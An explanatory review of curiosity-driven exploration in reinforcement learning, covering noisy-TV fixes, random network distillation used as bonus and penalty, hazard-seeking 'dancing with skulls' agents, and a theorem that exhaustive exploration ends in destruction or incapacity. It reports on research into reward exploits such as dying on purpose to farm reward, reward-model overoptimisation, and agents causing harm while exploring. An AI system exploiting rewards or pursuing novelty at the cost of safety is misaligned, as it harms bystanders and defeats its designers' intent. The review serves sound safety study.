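| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The fall from 90.9% to 12.8% is the clearest evidence that inverse-model features don't protect against noise the agent can switch on. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Its protection against noise also involved a tradeoff, since it explored less than the other two methods when there was no noise.

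The method also did well in larger environments. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached 1,434 when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when the view changed to a random photograph whenever the agent stood still. It was the best method in both conditions, though a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better in the maze without noise.

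### Subtracting the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader reward. After each update, the agent should be rewarded for its model's net improvement on everything it has seen, with any damage to old knowledge counted against it. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history at every step.

A cancellation makes that unnecessary if the agent doesn't discount later rewards. Follow a single observation through training, and suppose the model's error on it goes from 8 to 5, then to 3, and stays there. The improvements are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the first error minus the last. The same holds for every observation, so the whole sum reduces to one term per visit:

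reward = error now − error at the end of training

For a learnable event, the final error is close to zero, so the reward is nearly the full current error. For static, the final error is as large as the current one, so the reward is almost zero. The two rewards from 1991 approximate this formula. The first sets the final error to zero, and the second replaces it with the error after one update.

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the state and the action. Its training target is the error just after each update. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the bonus there stays too high and the agent keeps going back, which gives the critic more data to correct the estimate.

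Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the model's error on the learnable half, where lower is better, and averaged over five runs:

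| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---:|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

One-step learning progress, the original fix for the noisy-TV problem, did much better than raw prediction error but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measurement based on a single observation. Random movement was a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls, so an agent moving randomly easily reaches the learnable half. It would probably do much worse in a maze.

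The visit-count result is harder to explain. Counting ignores whether a cell is learnable, but so does a random walk, which ended with less than half the error of the count-based agent. Some of the difference may therefore come from how this particular agent learned from its bonus.

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model finished learning. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent with the critic spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent moving randomly. These results come from one small grid, and Bhaskara and Wang leave Atari and other large environments to future work.

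### Disagreement between models

An agent can calculate the information gain of an observation only after making it. Caron and colleagues show how to estimate the gain before the agent acts:

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Calculating the expected information gain exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so researchers train several networks on the same data and treat each as one possible model. If all the networks give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of one bit, so the expected gain is zero. If half the networks are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, the average prediction is still 50%, but each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the expected gain is one bit. A bonus based only on the entropy of the average prediction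 would be the same in both cases.

Caron and colleagues compared these bonuses in a noisy version of *Mountain Car*, with 20 runs of 1,000 steps. With constant noise, random play and an agent with the information-gain bonus both got a return of −1,000 in every run. The information-gain bonus ignores noise, but by this measure the agent did no better than random play.

The bonus worked once the agent could plan with it. The agent used its networks to simulate ten possible futures of 100 steps each, added the expected information gain to every step, and trained its policy on the results. It solved the task in 17 of 20 runs with constant noise and in 18 of 20 when the noise depended on the car's position and speed. With the same planning but a bonus for the entropy of the average prediction, it solved the task in 10 and 8 runs, respectively.

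Planning made such a difference because an agent without it receives a bonus only after reaching an informative state. It first has to get there by luck, which was unlikely within 1,000 steps. The comparison is weaker evidence about settings with plentiful data, where Caron and colleagues think simpler methods may be good enough.

Their proof that the information-gain bonus fades to zero also does not establish how long this takes. For one standard type of model, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the world's behaviour is. With d = 6 and α = 2, halving the bonus takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for a bonus of 1/√N. They assume that the agent collects its data passively, and an agent that chooses its observations well may learn faster.

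### The alarm and the display

In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, the agent can always choose between inspecting the alarm and playing with the display, which allows these rewards to be compared without the complications of training. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

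An agent can learn only two bits about this alarm, covering whether it rings and when. In play, display steps alternate with steps at which the alarm may ring. Each display step shows a colour chosen by a fair coin toss, so it always brings one bit of surprise, however long play continues. With a discount of 0.99, the surprise from the colours alone adds up to about 50 bits, but it teaches the agent nothing. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore chooses play at every discount below 1.

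The count bonus also favours play over any finite period of 64 steps or more. Over unlimited time it favours neither mode, because in both the total bonus is infinite and the average per step is zero.

Empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes, leads the agent to play for a different reason. The agent chooses the digit on the display by pressing buttons, which gives it one bit of influence at each display step and none at an alarm step, an average of half a bit per step. After inspection the display goes blank and the influence drops to zero, so only an agent that never inspects gets the maximum reward.

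Agents rewarded for changes in their beliefs do choose inspection, as long as they discount the future or plan for a limited time. But some of these rewards fail in other cases. In one example, there are four unknown bits, and so 16 possible worlds. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, the first option gets 1.875. The second gets 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, even though it is less informative. Information gain ranks the options correctly, at four bits and three bits.

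Viteri and colleagues call one way of acting strictly better than another if its records can be converted, to any desired accuracy, into the records the other would have produced, but not vice versa. They prove that a strictly better way of acting always yields more total undiscounted information, so an agent that maximises this total will never choose a strictly worse option. The result holds if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a nonzero probability.

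The guarantee doesn't cover the alarm because the alarm could ring after any delay, which makes the number of possible worlds infinite. After ten opportunities without a ring, an agent in play assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to a later ring. On average, it ends up with as much total information as an agent that inspected. But however long it waits, there are worlds in which the alarm has yet to ring and the agent's records are the same as they would be if the alarm never rang. Total information is an average over worlds, weighted by the agent's initial beliefs, so a mistake in a world that seemed unlikely from the start barely affects it.

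The guarantee also can't resolve a conflict between learning one thing and learning another. If a machine lets the agent read one of two unknown bits and then shuts down, at least one bit stays unknown whatever the agent chooses.

### What a repaired agent can reach

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues had both players in a game of *Pong* learn from curiosity alone, and the rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the emulator, the program that runs the game. The background began to change colour at random, the controls stopped responding, and the policy, which had never seen anything like this, stopped working. The agent had no safeguard that could fail there, but ordinary prediction error had led it to a state that its developers apparently hadn't anticipated, in a game with little noise to distract it.

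In a noisy environment, an agent with the noisy-TV problem fails to explore. The prediction-error agent in Bhaskara and Wang's grid almost stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps, and the *Mountain Car* agent with inverse-model features visited an eighth of the cells. Repairs send the agent back to states it can learn about. This implies that a repaired agent will reach untested but learnable states more reliably, though none of these experiments tested that. Filtering out noise is unlikely to keep the agent away from the dangerous ones, because many hazards are regular. A hot stove burns whoever touches it, and a command that deletes files deletes them every time. A bonus for learning progress or information gain rewards the agent for discovering such facts if it doesn't yet know them. The bonus runs out once the agent has learned them, which limits repeated harm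 in the same way as a fading count bonus.

An agent that stops exploring because of the noisy-TV problem could still be unsafe. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* settled at a boundary where a small random difference changed everything it saw. A robot at the top of a staircase is in a similar position, since a slight slip decides whether it next sees the landing or the floor below. A bonus for prediction error could keep it there, and the same random slips that hold its interest would also make it fall.

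## Random network distillation: one novelty signal used to seek rare states and to avoid them

Random network distillation (RND) still rewards prediction error, but the agent's model predicts the output of another neural network instead of what happens next. Both networks take as input the screen the agent has just reached. The other network's weights are set at random and never change, so the same screen always gives the same output. Burda and colleagues introduced the method in October 2018, in the same paper that describes the agent stuck between two rooms.

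### How the signal works

Two networks take the same screen as input. The target network turns it into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network is trained to output the same list, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two lists. The predictor trains on the screens the agent visits, so the bonus falls for those screens and similar ones.

A small example shows why the error measures novelty and how it can fail. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target computes 2x₁ + 3x₂. The predictor starts with both weights at zero. If x₂ has been zero in every state so far, training can correct the first weight but not the second, so the predictor ends up computing 2x₁. The bonus, which is the squared error, is then 0 for the familiar state (1, 0) and 9 for the new state (0, 1), where the predictor outputs 0 and the target outputs 3. But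 the bonus is also 0 for (100, 0), even if the agent has never been near it. Real networks aren't linear, but they too can generalize correctly to states the agent has never visited.

Burda and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to test whether the predictor's error stays high on unfamiliar inputs. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of pictures fixed, and measured its error on new pictures of the other digit. The error fell as that digit's share of the training pictures rose. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't make the predictor generalize too far, but later work disputes this conclusion.

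The fixed target solves the problem at the boundary between two rooms. Chance still decides which room the agent sees next, but each screen has one correct output, and after enough visits the predictor has learned to predict both. OpenAI, Burda's employer at the time, announced that RND was immune to the noisy-TV problem. That description is fair when chance picks from a limited number of screens, but less convincing for a television showing static, where every frame is a new input.

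The agent also estimates its future task reward and future bonus separately, then adds the two estimates, so each can follow different rules. Burda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so a task reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%. They also counted bonuses, but not task rewards, beyond a game-over, which affects how much the agent loses by dying.

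### From a record score to a standard component

RND averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The bonus also raised the average from 0 to 1,859 in *Venture* and from 105 to 8,666 in *Private Eye*. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* no agent scored any points. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found all 24 and finished the level. Agents with no task reward still found more than half the rooms.

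Burda and colleagues think RND is good at local decisions, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, and poor at long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last two doors are one behind the other. To finish the level, the agent has to walk past nearer doors that would give it points immediately, which it rarely did.

Later systems beat these scores, but researchers kept using RND as a component. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used it for the part of their bonus that measures novelty across all of training. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), the two networks take a language model's internal features as input, and their prediction error serves as a novelty reward while the model learns to reason. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) explains why such a simple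 method works well. The gap between a random function and its trained copy roughly measures the uncertainty that remains after learning from the data. The agent also estimates the sum of future gaps, so it can plan a route towards them.

Other researchers have tried to make the error behave more like a visit count. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, point out two faults. Before training, some states get a larger bonus than others only because both networks are random. After long training, the errors no longer distinguish states the agent has visited often from those it has visited rarely.

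Their remedy uses several random targets. Each time a state appears, the program picks one target at random for the predictor to match. After n visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the n picks. The square of this average is expected to exceed the square of the true mean by the variance divided by n. Comparing the predictor's output with the known mean and variance of the targets therefore estimates 1/n, much as in the coin-flipping network. In a test on a small dataset, this reduced the KL divergence between the trained bonus and 1/√n from 0.095 to 0.048. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same inconsistency by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

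### Dancing with skulls

A short section titled "Dancing with skulls" in the 2018 paper describes agents that seemed to seek out danger. Once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them and the bonus there stays high.

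The paper's explanation for this observation is tentative, and it includes no controlled test. It also doesn't report how often the agents behaved this way or what bonus they earned for it. A plot of the bonus during an episode gives some support. Its caption links eight spikes to narrow escapes from an enemy and four to losing a life, compared with three for difficult obstacles and two for picking up objects. But the plot covers only one episode, and spikes at dangerous moments don't show that danger caused the later behaviour.

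At least one other explanation fits just as well, which is that the agent is attracted by the skull's movement. If the agent and the skull can each be in 50 places, a room with a skull has 2,500 possible screens, whereas an empty room has 50. The predictor would need much longer to learn them all, and a harmless rolling ball would be just as attractive. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the skull with a harmless object that moves in the same way and counting the jumps. The difference matters outside games because an agent attracted by rarity would seek out hazards that are hard to survive, whereas one attracted by movement would seek out busy scenes, many of which are safe.

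*RIDE* (2020) measured the RND bonus for different events in a maze with locked doors, keys and a ball. The bonus averaged 0.0034 for opening a door, 0.0027 for picking up the ball, and 0.0025 for other actions, such as walking and turning. Within an episode, handling an object often earned a smaller bonus than moving around. This evidence is indirect because nothing in the maze was dangerous, but it is a reason to doubt that RND always gives its largest bonuses to dramatic events.

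*SMiRL* (2019) compared novelty-seeking agents with one rewarded for keeping its surroundings familiar. One test was *Tetris*, in which the player loses when the blocks reach the top. Agents with RND or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores fell during training. A novelty bonus can therefore push an agent towards defeat in a game where disorder leads to losing, though this is evidence about disorder rather than about rare hazards.

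### What a death costs a curious agent

Other evidence from the same group seems to conflict with this. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on curiosity alone learned to avoid dying, although their reward included no penalty for it. In *Breakout*, for example, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the player survives. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so dying earned little curiosity reward. A curious agent has no such reason to avoid death if the restart leads somewhere new.

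The researchers had hidden the end of each game from these agents so that losing all later reward would not itself be a reason to stay alive, as it was with the lava walls. When the end is visible, a constant reward of 1 per step is enough to produce a high score in *Breakout*. With the signal removed, a death is an ordinary transition, and how bad it is for the agent depends on the rewards that follow.

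That cost can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 per step at the edge of the territory it knows, with a discount of 0.99, so its future bonus is worth 100. If the bonus stops at a game-over, dying costs all 100. If the bonus continues into the next game, dying costs only the time the agent needs to walk back through familiar rooms that pay nothing:

cost = 100 × (1 − 0.99^k)

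where k is the number of steps back. The cost is about 10 if the walk takes ten steps, 40 if it takes fifty, and 95 if it takes three hundred. An agent near the start of the game can thus die almost for free.

Burda and colleagues wanted this effect. They describe a player called Alice who suspects that a tricky jump leads to a secret room. Suppose the jump kills her half the time and the new room would be worth 160, compared with 100 for playing on safely. If death ends everything, jumping is worth 80 on average, so she should not jump. If death only means a walk of fifty steps, a failed jump is still worth about 60, which raises the average to 110, so she should jump. In their experiments without task reward, agents whose bonus continued across game-overs explored more rooms. With task reward, these agents again explored more rooms, but their average score hardly changed.

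The agent's task return counted only rewards earned before it died. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. A bug at OpenAI once set an array to zero, which made task returns continue across game-overs. The team noticed only because the agent's estimate of its future task reward looked suspiciously periodic.

The two rules may help explain the timing of the dance with the skull. An agent that dies while it still expects task reward loses all of that reward. Once it has collected all the task reward it knows how to get, dying only delays its collection of bonuses. Burda and colleagues saw the agents playing with hazards at this later stage. The behaviour is also compatible with an aversion to dying, since an agent that successfully jumps over a skull earns the bonus and stays alive.

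### Harm that doesn't restart the game

If a robot breaks a vase, it stays where it is, and the broken vase is something new to look at. Because there is no restart, it makes no difference whether the bonus continues across restarts or stops at them. An operator could penalize accidents by sending the robot back to its starting point after each one, but the formula above would still apply, and the robot would lose only the time it takes to return.

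The alternative is to measure the harm and penalise it. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a robot hand with force sensors. Their penalty depends on how much the force rises from one step to the next. It is 0.12 for a rise of one newton and almost 5 for a rise of five, so gentle contact incurs little penalty. With only the task reward and this penalty, the hand learned to touch nothing, because it met the penalty long before it found any task reward. Adding a reward for surprise got it to make contact again.

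They found that it worked best to reward surprise about the penalty itself, so that the hand explored how hard it could press. But they warn that an ordinary surprise reward of this kind would make violent impacts acceptable wherever the hand couldn't yet predict them. They therefore multiply the surprise by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls towards 0 as the penalty grows:

combined reward = factor × surprise + (1 − factor) × penalty

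For a hard impact, the factor is close to 0, so only the negative penalty counts. Their surprise signal comes from a group of five networks rather than RND, but the same conflict would arise with any novelty bonus. The solution also needs a sensor for the harm and a designer who anticipated it, and both may be missing for an untested state.

### Subtracting the error

A designer who wants an agent to keep to familiar states can subtract the error instead of adding it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simple learning rule to select whether the agent maximises or minimises surprise, depending on how much control it has over the disorder around it. Researchers have tested subtraction most thoroughly in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. Developers use this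 approach when trial and error would be too dangerous or expensive, for example in healthcare or driving.

Overestimating the value of unrecorded actions is a characteristic failure of offline learning. The agent estimates the value of each action partly from the value of the best action available afterwards, and some of those later actions never appear in the recordings. The network has to estimate their values without data, and some estimates will be far too high. An agent that can act would try such an action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't test the action, so the error remains and spreads backwards to every state that leads there.

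Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed penalising unfamiliar actions with an exploration bonus turned negative. The obvious way to do this is to subtract the bonus from the reward, but that has almost no effect. Training only ever uses the rewards of recorded actions, and for those the error is close to zero. The overestimates come in through the value of the next action, so the penalty has to go there:

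training target = reward + γ × [value of next action − w × error for next action]

Here the policy being trained chooses the next action, which may not appear in the recorded data. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent can choose between a recorded action with a value of 10 and a penalty of 0.1, and an unrecorded action with a guessed value of 30 and a penalty of 25. With naive subtraction, the agent chooses the unrecorded action, and the target is about 30.6. With the penalty inside the brackets, the values become 9.9 and 5, so the agent chooses the recorded action, and the target is 10.8. Rezaeifar and colleagues prove that both versions would lead to the same policy if the agent could calculate exact values for every state and action. They differ only because the agent has to learn from limited data. Rezaeifar and colleagues also show that their method is a limiting case of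 a KL penalty, the more common way to keep a policy near its data.

### A disagreement about RND, and the scores

Rezaeifar and colleagues couldn't get this to work with RND. In their tests, RND's errors for recorded actions were close to its errors for random ones, so they instead used another network's error in reconstructing the action. Their agent averaged 50.3 on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, about the same as the best earlier method (52.3) and about twice the score of an agent that copied the recorded actions (25.0).

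In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test and found that RND could tell recorded actions from unfamiliar ones after all. The only difference they found in the published code was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than its target, so it may have been too small to match the target even on the recordings. Making their own predictor larger than the target caused the opposite problem, because it then sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar actions as well.

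The penalty has to help the policy return to familiar actions as well as detect unfamiliar ones. Nikulin and colleagues trained policies on the penalty alone, which should have taught them to copy the recordings, but with most designs the policies didn't learn to do so. In a small example, the penalty's slope pointed towards the recorded action only when the policy was already near it. When they used a target network in which the state rescales and shifts the action's features, the slope was smooth everywhere and the policies learned to copy the recordings.

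Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, list scores for several versions of the penalty, all with the same underlying learning algorithm. On this scale, 0 is roughly the level of random actions and 100 that of an expert. The first column averages 18 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, and the second averages six in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze:

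| Penalty | Locomotion | Maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| RND with several targets (Yang and colleagues) | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| RND with a redesigned target (Jeong and colleagues) | 87.8 | 76.6 |

Nikulin and colleagues had reported 85.2 and 76.6 for their version of RND, with fewer runs. Maze scores vary widely between runs, so the order of the three penalties is less certain than the gap between any of them and no penalty. Even when trained on recordings of an expert hopping robot, an agent with no penalty chose bad actions that weren't in the recordings, and it scored 0.7. With RND, it scored about 110.

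These scores measure how well the agent does its task, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. The penalty only teaches the policy to avoid unfamiliar actions in familiar states, because the next state in each training example comes from the recordings and only the next action can be new. If a gust of wind pushes the robot into a posture that appears in no recording, its training gives us no particular reason to expect it to behave well there.

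### Checking for novelty while the system runs

A novelty signal can only help in an unfamiliar state if it is active when the agent gets there. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system with a safety mechanism whose threshold depends on the error of the car's world model. The worse the model predicted the latest change on the road, the lower the threshold and the sooner the mechanism steps in. This signal is ordinary prediction error, which would attract the car to chaotic junctions if used as a reward, but here makes it more cautious at them.

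*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies a similar check to language models. A common way to get better answers is to generate many and keep the one that a reward model, a network trained to score answers, rates highest. With more answers to choose from, it becomes more likely that a bad one will get a mistakenly high score. Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on typical answers and subtracted its error on each new answer from that answer's score, so an unusual answer needed a much higher rating to be chosen.

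On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% when the reward model alone selected the answers, and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512. The predictor in this version had to match the reward model's own internal features rather than a random target. At one setting of the penalty, the final accuracy was 81.0% with those features and 74.9% with a random target.

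On a harder set of reasoning problems, unlike those the predictor had trained on, the reward model alone ended at 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, gave 22.1%. The reward model therefore made results worse on these problems, and adding the penalty only partly offset the damage.

In both offline reinforcement learning and this method, the developer trains the predictor once on selected data and then keeps it fixed, whereas an exploring agent's predictor keeps learning from the states the agent visits. A fixed predictor is better suited to a safety check. If a developer trained one on the situations in which a learned safeguard had passed its tests, a large prediction error would suggest an untested state. None of these experiments tried this, and it would work only to the extent that the error reliably indicates unfamiliar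 states.

### When the error is wrong

Jeong and colleagues trained the predictor on points arranged in a ring. The empty middle of the ring is far from every training point, but the error there was about as low as on the ring itself, because the predictor matched the target even where it had no data. They call this failure overgeneralisation, and the 2018 test with digits had seemed to rule it out.

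The consequences of an error depend on the sign in front of it:

| Mistake | Error added as a bonus | Error subtracted as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar state gets a low error | The agent has little reason to explore it | The agent can go there without data to guide it |
| A familiar state gets a high error | The agent keeps going back | The agent avoids a state that the data cover |

To explain the failure, Jeong and colleagues split the target's output into patterns, some of which the predictor learns easily and some of which it hardly learns at all. In an idealised model of training, each pattern contributes to the error in proportion to

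(λ/(p + λ))² × the target's variation in that pattern

where p measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, an easy pattern with p = 9 counts with a weight of 0.01, and a hard one with p = 0.25 counts with a weight of 0.64. The error is therefore informative only if the target varies in ways that the predictor finds hard. In standard RND, the two networks usually have the same design, so the target probably varies mostly in ways that are easy.

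Their solution replaces the target network with a set of random cosine waves and lets the designer choose the distance scale over which the waves vary. With a larger scale, the waves vary more slowly, so nearby states have more similar targets and the predictor can guess one from the other. When the distance between two states equals the chosen scale, their targets have a similarity of 0.61. At three times that distance, the similarity is 0.01, and the predictor can infer almost nothing about one target from the other.

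The new target improved both uses of the signal. It gave the best locomotion average in the earlier table when the signal was subtracted as a penalty. With the signal added as a bonus, it helped agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* keep improving after the others had levelled off, and it was the only method to reach 80% success in a task where a robot arm pushes an object. These exploration results are averages over five runs.

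A target that varies quickly also reacts more strongly to noise. Suppose ten of the numbers that describe a state are random noise, with a spread equal to the chosen scale. Two views of the same state then have an average similarity of 0.4%, so the predictor treats each as new. Jeong and colleagues say that their design doesn't remove the noisy-TV problem. An exploring agent could still get stuck in front of the static, and an agent trained to avoid novelty could stay away from a well-recorded place because its camera image is grainy there.

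## A theorem that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

Agents in Atari games can start again after a mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied exploration in worlds that never restart. They proved that, under one assumption about the world it is in, an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" if it explores enough to be sure of eventually doing as well as it can in any world. An incapacitated agent can no longer bring about its own destruction.

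### Asymptotic optimality and the "No Heaven" assumption

The agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted return, rescaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. A world is any rule that produces observations and rewards with probabilities that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. It may change over time or contain *traps*, which are states from which the agent can never return to the states it came from. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent earns a reward only when it correctly says whether the number of the current step is prime or composite.

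An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, its value approaches the best value still available to it. The strong version requires the gap between the two values to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero. Suppose one lever pays out with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better lever approaches 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse lever as long as it does so ever more rarely.

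As in Strehl and Littman's proof, the agent's performance is compared only with what is possible from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as acting optimally.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual world makes the agent's value approach 1, which would mean near-maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. The agent can still get the maximum reward infinitely often, provided that this doesn't fill nearly all of the future that counts towards its value.

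### Why the agent must try everything

The proof rests on a "try everything" lemma. According to this lemma, if a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it, a strongly optimal agent in that situation will try every fixed course of action that a program can compute. It will follow each one infinitely often, for as many steps in a row as one likes.

Suppose an agent walks past a red button every day but presses it only three times in total. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth press, after which every reward is 1.

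1. A computer could simulate the second world, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.
2. The agent never presses a fourth time, so it would see the same things in both worlds and act in the same way.
3. In the second world, the best policy in front of the button is to press it, which has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because it earns only what the real world pays.
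4. The agent passes the button infinitely often, so this shortfall never goes away, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument holds however many times the button has done nothing, because there is a computable world that matches all of that experience and gives a reward on the next press. So the agent can never stop pressing for good. The proof extends to a course of several steps by induction. If the agent completes all but the last step infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined reward, and the same argument applies to that step.

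To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent repeatedly has the chance to take a course of action that would destroy it with probability at least ε each time. Its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Since the agent makes infinitely many attempts, it is certain to be destroyed unless the opportunities stop. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the opportunities may continue but become ever rarer.

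The proof applies to any event, not just destruction, as long as the agent keeps getting chances to cause it. An injury to a bystander is one example.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the alternative to destruction. Cohen and colleagues justify it by noting that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent with no such means must have lost much of its normal capacity. They concede that the word doesn't suit a program that only plays chess. The formal condition also covers agents that few people would call incapacitated, such as one that becomes sturdier with practice. If its n-th attempt is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)², it has a 50% chance of surviving forever. The risk per attempt eventually falls below any fixed ε, so the event counts as having become inaccessible.

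### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't specify when destruction or incapacity occurs. An agent can explore infinitely often but very rarely. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it never stops exploring, but on average it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps and 7 more times by the billionth. That is still too little exploration for asymptotic optimality in every computable world, because the agent could miss features that appear only at exponentially rare moments.

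The theorem rules out an agent that is certain both to find the best behaviour in any world and to stay safe in a dangerous one. It doesn't predict that a robot with an exploration bonus will destroy itself, because few agents are guaranteed to find the best behaviour in every world. Cohen and colleagues discuss three theoretical designs that are, two of which explore according to how much information they expect to gain. All three try everything even in worlds where the No Heaven Assumption fails. The neural-network agents that play Atari games with novelty bonuses have no comparable guarantee, and a count bonus outweighs a penalised harm for only a finite number of visits.

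The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that simply maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, called *Bayes-optimal*, because such an agent can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, so step 0 gets 1/4 and step 1 gets 1/12. The discount factor is 0.9.

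If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries the risky action once at step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that it earns 1 for ever. Otherwise it loses one step and then goes back to the safe action:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Exploring at once is therefore worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. The value of another try is then at most

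(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already be enough. The agent accepts a small chance of missing a permanent reward, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

This agent stops because a failed try loses it half a point, not because of any danger. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids a real hazard only if it believes the hazard is likely enough before experiencing it directly.

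### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that the world is *ergodic*, meaning that any state is reachable from any other under some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a crashed helicopter can't fly back to where it was.

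In an ergodic world, a bad action only wastes time, so an algorithm can safely head for whatever it has visited least. The same algorithm will head for traps if the world has them, because the agent has rarely or never visited those either. Resetting the agent after each episode, as in a video game, has the same effect as assuming ergodicity, so success there is little evidence of how the algorithm would handle traps.

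*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-action example to show why some assumption is unavoidable. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here unless the agent has prior knowledge, can undo its action or can ask for help.

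### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its action. At every other step, it takes the action with the best expected return under its beliefs. The mentor could be a person or an existing program, and needs to be safe but not especially skilled.

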